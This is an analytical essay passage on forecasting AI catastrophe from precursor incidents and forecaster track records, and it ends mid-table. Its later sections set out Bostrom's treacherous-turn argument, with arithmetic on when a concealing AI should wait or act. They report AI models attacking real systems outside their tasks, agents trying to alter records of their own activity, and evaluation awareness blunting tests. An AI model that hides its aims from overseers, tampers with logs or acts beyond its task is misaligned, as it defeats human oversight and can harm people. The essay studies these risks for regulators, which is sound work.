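The 1977 event came 18 months before a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the core was severely damaged. This is the clearest case here of a small accident foretelling a large one by the same mechanism. But the NRC calculated the 0.1% figure afterwards, so it was not a forecast.

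Counting precursors would miss most of the risk in the NRC's data. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of these, both involving a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. A forecaster who predicted about seven precursors a year would have been right about the number even if they had not foreseen those two.

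As with the airlines, precursors can also become more or less dangerous while their number stays the same. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied a severe accident about once in 430 years of reactor operation. Precursors were no rarer in 1980 and 1981, but the estimate fell to about once in 6,250 years, partly because plants had more reliable systems and extra protection. Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because its models and rules for selecting events kept changing.

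Nobody can check these probabilities closely against real disasters. The NRC lists 21 significant precursors after Three Mile Island, and their estimated probabilities of core damage add up to about 0.11. If those estimates are right, there was about a 90% chance that none of the 21 would damage a core, and none did. But if every true probability had been ten times higher, there would still have been about a 31% chance of no core damage, so several decades of outcomes cannot rule out a tenfold error.

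The estimates are also only as complete as the models. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors, plus 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or for which they had too little information. A fire caused the worst event in the table, but in 2024 most of the plant models still left out internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts had to assess those risks separately. The NRC has called the programme a "partial check" on the accident scenarios that its risk assessments predict. Sattison adds that the models may be inadequate if an important event doesn't fit them.

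An AI regulator could borrow the method and ask forecasters for a conditional probability of catastrophe after every serious incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. That would reveal disagreements like Dora and Emil's but not settle them. Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough for analysts to be confident they have identified the possible accident sequences. Reactor analysts can start from known equipment and the known ways it can fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system's escape from a test would lead to mass deaths, so the probability would depend largely on the forecaster's own judgement.

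## Whether good forecasters of ordinary events are good forecasters of catastrophe

Because an estimate of AI catastrophe depends mostly on the forecaster's judgement, regulators would like to know whether people who forecast ordinary events well also forecast catastrophes well. Researchers have no record of catastrophes to test this on, so they have compared the catastrophic risk estimates of accurate and inaccurate forecasters, and checked whether experts who do well on some questions also do well on others.

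### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next few years and others ran to 2100. The participants also tried to change each other's minds. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few succeeded, even though they could win prize money for persuading others.

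They disagreed most about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives these figures for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and FRI compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the third percentile of the participants.

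Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

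An algorithm that assumes nothing will change did about as well as 169 skilled people on these questions, even though, like Cora, it would never warn of an unprecedented disaster. This should worry anyone who plans to choose evaluators by their records.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
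| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

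Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters.

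The AI experts' record on AI progress is some reason to put more trust in their higher extinction estimate, because a person who expects powerful AI to arrive late has less reason to worry about it this century. But a forecaster can be right about a mathematics medal and still be wrong about whether a powerful AI system would escape control, or whether people could stop it if it did.

### What a correlation near zero means

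FRI also checked whether people with better short-run scores gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Selecting only the most accurate participants would therefore have produced much the same typical estimate as selecting only the least accurate.

The result can establish only that accuracy on these questions does not help to choose between the estimates of extinction risk. It doesn't mean that the accurate forecasters were wrong about extinction. The correlation is between each person's score on 38 questions and the risk estimate they gave in 2022, so it would be the same whether the true risk was 0.01% or 10%.

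A strong correlation would have been hard to interpret too. If the best scorers had given lower estimates of catastrophe, that might have been because they knew more about the risks, or because they gave low probabilities to anything unusual. That habit earns good scores as long as nothing unusual happens.

The result is also compatible with a modest link between skill and risk estimates. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. The accuracy scores are noisy too. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulated contests to argue that even 100 questions are too few to show reliably who is more accurate in the long term. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores on the 38 questions, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15. The questions could clearly separate the participants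 from the general public, but the participants differed much less from one another.

Experts and superforecasters also agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about extinction. The questions they agreed on can't show which group is right about extinction, for the same reason that more forecasts of safeguard failures could not distinguish Dora from Emil.

People who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from biological and nuclear disasters, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The correlation could partly reflect sound reasoning, since AI might make the other disasters more likely. The estimates could also depend on a general outlook that short-run questions barely test.

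Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Reciprocal scoring rewards this skill, so a regulator who chose forecasters this way would have favoured lower estimates. But people whose views are close to the group's may simply find the group easier to predict.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI plans to look at whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction. This would test forecasters over a longer range than any tournament results so far, but it still wouldn't test their forecasts of catastrophes.

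### Cooke's classical model

Since the 1980s, engineers and scientists have used test questions to decide which experts to trust. In the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts answer the questions that matter, along with "seed questions" from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. The experts' results on the seed questions determine how much weight their other answers get. Governments and researchers have used the method to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

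One seed question in a study of food poisoning asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw minced beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. An expert gives three numbers: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. Over many questions, 5% of the answers should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. If pⱼ are these expected shares and sⱼ are the shares observed over N seed questions, the expert's "statistical accuracy" is

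P(χ² > 2N Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)),

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly by chance.

If ten answers fall into an expert's four ranges as 1, 4, 4 and 1, the expert's accuracy score is 0.83. An overconfident expert with 4, 1, 1 and 4 scores about 0.000005. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. Analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, usually giving no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff. They then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

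There is good evidence that experts differ in skill. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of their probabilities.

Researchers tested whether the differences were luck by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. Shuffling spreads good and bad answers evenly, so if some experts are consistently better, the real panel should differ from the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies.

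They also tested the weights on new questions, by calculating them from about 80% of the seed questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to hold two back, and they averaged the results over all of them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million times. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reported an earlier round of the same test, in which performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

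But the weighted forecasts scored better because they were narrower. Their average statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43, below the 0.54 for equal weights. For most purposes the lower accuracy is acceptable, since a range half as wide is much more useful. It could be unacceptable when forecasting a catastrophe, because the narrower range may exclude the extreme outcome that a regulator most needs to know about.

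Not every test has favoured the method. An early one, which held back one question at a time, found that performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Colson and Cooke object that this design is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses so far have been heads. The experts deserve equal weight. But holding back one tail leaves an extra head among the remaining tosses, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast then gives tails a 32% chance on the held-back toss, instead of 50%.

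### Held-out questions are still ordinary questions

An analyst who holds back two seed questions out of ten learns whether the other eight help to predict those two. Somebody could answer all ten. The questions that matter rarely get an answer, which is why the analyst consulted experts, and Colson and Cooke accept that a true test on them is seldom possible. Cooke and colleagues say that their results might not extend to those questions if something specific to the seed questions caused the differences between experts. The shuffling test doesn't remove this doubt, because it also relies on seed questions.

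The accuracy score is also a poor test of how well experts forecast catastrophes. Each expert gives only a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, so the score is unaffected by how the expert spreads probability within the top 5%. An expert who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance and one who thinks it has a 0.001% chance could give the same three numbers. Cooke's information score doesn't help much, because it is designed to be insensitive to the tails.

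The weights can also depend heavily on which seed questions an analyst picks, an objection that *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) attributes to several critics. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight with some sets and all of it with others. More questions would help, but perhaps not enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

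Cooke's method offers one practical lesson for AI. Analysts start by describing an experiment that would answer the main question if they could run it, and this often leads them to similar measurements that already exist. In the ice sheet study, agreeing on the seed questions took longer than writing them. For Abaluck's biological attack, the same exercise might lead to trials of how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work, though those trials wouldn't show what a determined attacker would do.

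### How far Tetlock's results reach

People expect forecasting skill to carry over from one topic to another mainly because of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work. His team chose its superforecasters from more than 3,000 volunteers during a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. People picked for unusually good results usually do less well afterwards, because some of their success was luck, but the superforecasters stayed accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions on many subjects.

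That is good evidence of transfer between ordinary questions, but Tetlock has been cautious about extending it to extreme events. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 article in which he and Nassim Taleb wrote that nobody knew how to design a tournament to test probabilities below 1%. Even if somebody did, they doubted that anyone would live long enough to run it. They also thought it wrong to use forecasting tools for revolutions and market crashes. They saw improving short-run forecasts and preparing for extreme risks as complements rather than substitutes.

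Good long-range forecasters are also hard to identify, even when the events aren't rare, because the results come too late. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues consider ordinary tournaments a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whether machine learning researchers, superforecasters or prediction markets do best. It treats extrapolating from those results to long-range questions as an open problem.

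### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nobody has a sound basis for any probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, they say, and each fails:

- **Induction** needs a reference class of similar past events. Geopolitical events have only rough ones, and AI extinction has none.
- **Deduction** uses a reliable model of how the event would come about. No such model exists for AI. Some people have estimated the computing power that human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but this requires shaky assumptions and leaves out whether humans would lose control.
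- **Subjective judgement** is what remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results guesses. They point to the XPT, where forecasters' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

Asteroids are an example of an extinction risk that people can estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use physics, supported by data from nuclear tests, to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Small impacts are good precursors because the same physical process produces the large ones.

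The lack of induction and deduction might not matter if a forecaster's track record could justify a subjective estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't, because we can't tell from a record whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and they assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

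These numbers are so large because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, their forecasts would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%, and luck on those questions would affect both equally. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%, and an agency could ask just those.

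Gross overestimates are even easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and that result will favour the lower figure by a factor of about 20. So Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic about testing forecasts of rare events that come in large numbers, such as failures on individual AI queries. They are right about extinction, because nobody can observe 300 independent occasions on which it might happen.

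They accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at predicting them. They would also allow forecasts of AI's economic effects to inform less drastic policies. But they reject using extinction probabilities to justify costly restrictions, because governments owe people an explanation they could reasonably accept.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The objection seems right, because a decision not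 to restrict AI also depends on some view of the risk.

Another reader argued that the probabilities are even less useful than the essay claims, because it is unclear what assumptions about safety work they are based on. The chance that an asteroid causes a disaster if nobody tries to deflect it is clearly defined. But AI companies try to make their products controllable as a normal part of development, so there is no obvious "no action" case to estimate. Abaluck's contract partly avoids this problem by specifying which safeguards are missing.

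Hickman replied that short-run records are useful mainly for exposing people who keep getting AI wrong, and the XPT results give this view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's extinction estimates deserved attention, it was those of forecasting experts, because AI experts tend to forecast worse. On the XPT questions resolved since then, the two groups were equally accurate overall, but superforecasters did worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters also underestimated later AI progress the most.

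None of the replies supplies the missing evidence for a particular extinction estimate, but they weaken the case for ignoring such estimates altogether. A million-death attack has closer precedents than extinction does, since past epidemics and terrorist attacks are at least roughly comparable to parts of it.

### AI forecasters

Abaluck's evaluators would be AI systems, which are now very good at forecasting ordinary events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters have also caught up with skilled humans on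 ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting benchmark.

These results make the first part of Abaluck's plan realistic. An automated evaluator could probably answer thousands of questions cheaply and build an excellent record on precursors. But the events still have to happen before anyone can score the answers, so a faster forecaster doesn't make catastrophe estimates easier to check. The doubts about human superforecasters apply to AI forecasters too.

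Some direct evidence also suggests that AI forecasting skill doesn't fully carry over even between kinds of ordinary question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on plain questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought newer systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Abaluck's contracts consist of conditional questions.

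An accurate conditional forecast may still mislead a regulator. Suppose OpenAI would release GPT-7 without biosecurity safeguards only if tests had shown that it knew little about biology. A forecaster would then be right to assign a low probability to an attack given such a release. But the regulator needs to know what would happen if OpenAI removed the safeguards from the model it actually has, which is a causal question.

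FRI is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused, then compare that with an AI's forecast. The same approach could test forecasts of rare disasters, since a computer can replay a game often enough for a one-in-1,000 collapse to happen dozens of times. Such a test would show whether an AI forecaster's skill at common events in the game extends to rare ones, in a world whose rules are known and don't change.

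## Strategic concealment

A cause shared by precursors and catastrophes usually makes both more likely, as careless management does in a mine. But an AI system that hid its behaviour could make a catastrophe more likely while making precursors rarer. A forecaster could then predict the fall in incidents perfectly without knowing that the risk of catastrophe had risen.

Strategic concealment means that an AI system hides what it has done, or holds back from what it would otherwise do, because it expects people to correct, restrict or replace it if they find out. A thorough search of the logs might reveal a hidden action, but not one the system held back from, because that action never took place.

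### Missed, withheld or hidden

Incidents can also go uncounted when nobody hides them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August a fourth incident, from January, was found in them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anyone who, at the end of July, scored forecasts of the number of incidents would have used a count that was too low. But if searches always miss about the same share of incidents, the trend in the count will still be right.

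The audits and penalties that Abaluck proposes can deter a developer's staff from hiding information from a regulator. Models that hide code from evaluators are a different problem, for which Abaluck proposes more oversight or tighter constraints. That would punish only the models that get caught, and models may hide code because they want to avoid constraints.

Strategic concealment would probably damage a precursor record the most because it should increase with capability. The systems best at hiding incidents may also be the most able to cause a catastrophe.

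### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this worry in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and called it the "treacherous turn". Bostrom was criticising the idea of keeping a new AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well there. The argument has five steps:

1. The system has a goal that its developers would reject if they knew about it.
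2. It understands that they would alter it or shut it down if it pursued this goal openly.
3. It could then no longer pursue the goal, so it does better by cooperating for now.
4. It can tell when people are watching and could stop it, and it behaves well at those times.
5. Once people can no longer stop it, it has no more reason to cooperate.

If all five are true, the system behaves like a safe one until it is too late. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, similarly warns that any current system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and act differently after release.

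Bostrom also imagines a whole society drawing the wrong conclusion from a record of precursors. Early AI systems cause accidents, such as driverless car crashes, but each generation causes fewer than the one before. After years of this, people conclude that smarter systems are safer. The trend is real among these early, clumsy systems, but it does not extend to the first system clever enough to hide its aims.

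The first step is the most disputed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. One of its four grounds, experience with earlier Anthropic models, is itself an inference from a track record. The others are how Anthropic trained the models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and tests of the models themselves. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

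The third step depends on how long the system can expect to stay in use. Suppose it would have a 1% chance of success if it acted today and a 20% chance if it acted in a year. If it has a 50% chance of still being in use then, waiting gives it a 10% chance of success, so it should wait. If it has only a 2% chance of still being in use, waiting gives it a 0.4% chance of success, so it should act now.

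Developers replace their models quickly. Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models in July 2026, and by November the company had moved on to Mythos 5.2. This is a reason to expect some early, clumsy attempts, unless a system thinks its successors will share its goal.

### When incidents fall

Suppose AI systems cause ten visible incidents a year, and then a share s of the systems begins to conceal. If those systems cause no more visible incidents, the expected number falls to 10(1 − s).

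Suppose also that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if no system conceals and 5% if they all do. For shares in between, it is

P(C) = 0.001(1 − s) + 0.05s.

The same fall in incidents could instead have occurred because developers repaired a share s of the systems, which now cause neither incidents nor catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.001(1 − s).

| Share of systems (s) | Expected incidents a year | Yearly risk if developers repaired them | Yearly risk if they are concealing |
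|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.08% | 1.08% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.05% | 2.55% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.02% | 4.02% |

A forecaster who tracks the number of incidents stays calibrated whichever explanation is true. If incidents come at random, the chance of at least one in the next month is about 57% in the first row and 15% in the last. The forecaster's expected Brier score improves from 0.246 to 0.130 because rarer incidents are easier to predict. But if the forecaster assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls in step with incidents, and the systems are concealing, the final estimate is about 200 times too low.

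A regulator needs some basis other than incident data for judging how likely concealment is, because both explanations predict the same counts. Let c be the probability that concealment explains the fall to two incidents a year. The risk is 0.0002 + 0.04c, which exceeds the original 0.1% when c is above 2%. So even a regulator who was 97% sure that developers had fixed the problem should be more worried than before incidents fell.

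That result depends heavily on the made-up 5%. If the risk were 1% when every system conceals, a fall in incidents would be bad news only if the probability of concealment were above 10%.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently had to interpret a fall of this kind. In July 2026 they were testing Mythos 5's hacking skills when it attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

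To find out whether other models would do the same, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. They measured how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
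| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the task was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When models suspected such a test, they generally didn't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising tests.

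The two zeros in the table also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its main reason was that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. A forecaster who predicted zero for both would get the same score on each, although GPT-5.5 is more concerning.

OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones, which we would not expect if the newer models were concealing a willingness to attack. But Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks no real person can get hurt may attack more freely, so the 32% could overstate how often Astra would attack outside a test. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore raise or lower a precursor count.

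### Suspecting a test is not planning to deceive

Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, has become much more common. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, Sonnet 4.5 expressed it 10% to 15% of the time, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research later found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

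*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. The figure is based on the model's internal activity and counts only cases in which awareness of being evaluated seemed to affect a real choice. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was in an evaluation. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how often suspicion changes behaviour.

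None of these figures shows that a model is planning to deceive anyone. Simulated tasks often look artificial, so a model that suspects a test may simply be right, and it may behave the same way when it isn't being tested. A model that writes down its suspicion is also at least open about that suspicion.

It matters more whether models behave the same way when they don't suspect a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2, so readers can't tell how large the effect of awareness is or even which way it goes. There is some evidence that being watched affects how models behave. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them a monitor was watching, which gives the monitor less to read, though it isn't misbehaviour.

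A clean test result is less informative if the model suspects it is being tested, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case of research sabotage in tests of four models, and a forecaster who predicted this would have earned a good score. But suppose a model behaves well in all 500 runs of a test. If its suspicions don't affect its behavior, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 20 runs are informative. We can then be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 14% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 20 runs may also be unusual. Forecasts that extrapolate from tests to deployment have the same weakness, because they assume that test and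 deployment queries come from the same distribution.

The evidence on awareness therefore supports the fourth step of Bostrom's argument, that a system can tell when people are watching, but it is much less informative about the first step, that the system has a goal worth hiding.

### Would imperfect concealers leak first?

The best reply to Bostrom is that AI systems are unlikely to become perfect concealers all at once. Before any system can hide everything, others will probably try and fail. If each of 20 earlier systems had an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be

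1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The reply predicts failed attempts at concealment, and recent incidents fit that prediction quite well. Rein (2026) observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face left plenty of evidence. In one case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. OpenAI has also disclosed that some of its agents tried to alter the records of their own activity, according to 凤凰网科技. The agents' written reasoning stayed readable, and METR found no sign that they had successfully tampered with it.

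The 10% may be too low, because a developer runs each system many times. A system with 1,000 independent chances to slip up, and a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each time, has a 63% chance of exposure. Developers can also search huge numbers of transcripts. Anthropic scanned about 481 million after its fourth incident came to light and found no others as serious. However, all copies of a system share the same habits, so the 1,000 chances are not really independent, and no search of transcripts will find a system that has only held back.

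The 20 systems are not independent either. Labs train successive models in similar ways and watch them with similar tools, so whatever hides one system's goal may hide the others' too. The chance of a warning can then be much lower:

| Chance of exposure for each of the 20 systems | Chance that at least one is exposed |
|---|---|
| 10%, independently | 88% |
| Either 20% for all of them or zero for all of them, with equal probability | 49% |
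| 10% for the first, falling by a fifth with each new system | 40% |
| 10%, but exposure always comes for all 20 or for none | 10% |

The difference matters most if no warning comes. Suppose a regulator initially sees a 10% chance that the systems are concealing something, and then none of the 20 is exposed. That probability should fall to 1.3% on the first row's assumptions, but only to 5.3% on the second row's. In the earlier example, a fall to two incidents a year was bad news if the probability of concealment was above 2%. The same quiet record should therefore reassure the regulator on the first row's assumptions and worry them on the second row's.

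Researchers who think oversight works fairly well today don't necessarily expect this to last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. Jordan Taylor's personal view is that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, but that we may be "playing on easy-mode today". Rein warns that logs help only if the AI system can't tamper with them.

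Few dispute that clumsy systems leak. The disagreement is over whether leaks will continue until systems become dangerous or stop earlier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives some reason to fear that they will stop earlier, though the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### Would anyone recognise a leak?

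A leak is useful as a warning only if somebody counts it and interprets it correctly. California's reporting rule for models that deceive their developers excludes deception that occurs in tests designed to provoke it. That is reasonable for a law about incidents, but researchers look for deception mainly in such tests, so a regulator who relied on the official count could miss the clearest warnings.

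Full records can still be hard to interpret. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated, which made the attack look like an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the task in simulation and adding facts to the model's notes that showed the target was a real person. With 16 such facts added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

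They conclude that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", which favoured whatever let it finish the task. This is worse than an honest mistake, but it isn't strategic concealment, since they don't think the model was pursuing a further goal. Reaching this conclusion took months of work and access to the model's private reasoning. They also think Anthropic's own monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company.

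If people recognised only three exposed systems in ten, each system's chance of giving a useful warning would fall from 10% to 3%. The chance of at least one such warning from 20 independent systems would fall from 88% to 46%.

Developers' response to one leak might also prevent the next. Training a model not to repeat some misbehaviour may remove the underlying tendency, or it may only teach the model to avoid what people noticed. Incidents would fall in either case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation, so an agency should at least keep such cases in its precursor record.

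### Precursors that are harder to hide

An agency could ask forecasters about things that a system can't easily control, such as how much a model's behavior changes when it identifies a situation as a likely test. Measuring this properly requires access to the model's internal workings, because that identification may not appear in its written output. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have such access for this reason.

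Abaluck's evaluators could see a lab's code and training runs, which should help. But they would be AI systems too, and Abaluck considers whether a lab's models might offer them something in return for misleading forecasts. As a defence, Abaluck proposes using several evaluators from different sources, not telling the labs which ones, and responding harshly to any communication between the two sides.

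Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether auditors find it. Taylor says auditors usually can if the model is aware of the goal. Because the researchers know what the goal is, they can score forecasts of whether the auditors will succeed, and they can repeat the exercise as often as they like. The scores would be direct evidence of calibration on concealment. Their main weakness is that a goal planted in today's models may be far easier to find than one that a more capable model developed during training and had reason to hide.

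## Correlated failures

When many AI systems are running, a forecaster can be right about how often each one fails and still be badly wrong about the chance that they fail together. This can happen even if no system conceals anything.

### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and each has a 0.1% chance of failing each day. The company can cope with a few failures, but 100 on the same day would be catastrophic. If the agents fail independently, about one fails per day, and 100 will practically never fail on the same day.

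Now add a trigger, such as a faulty software update, that comes about once in 10,000 days and makes every agent fail:

| | Independent failures only | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
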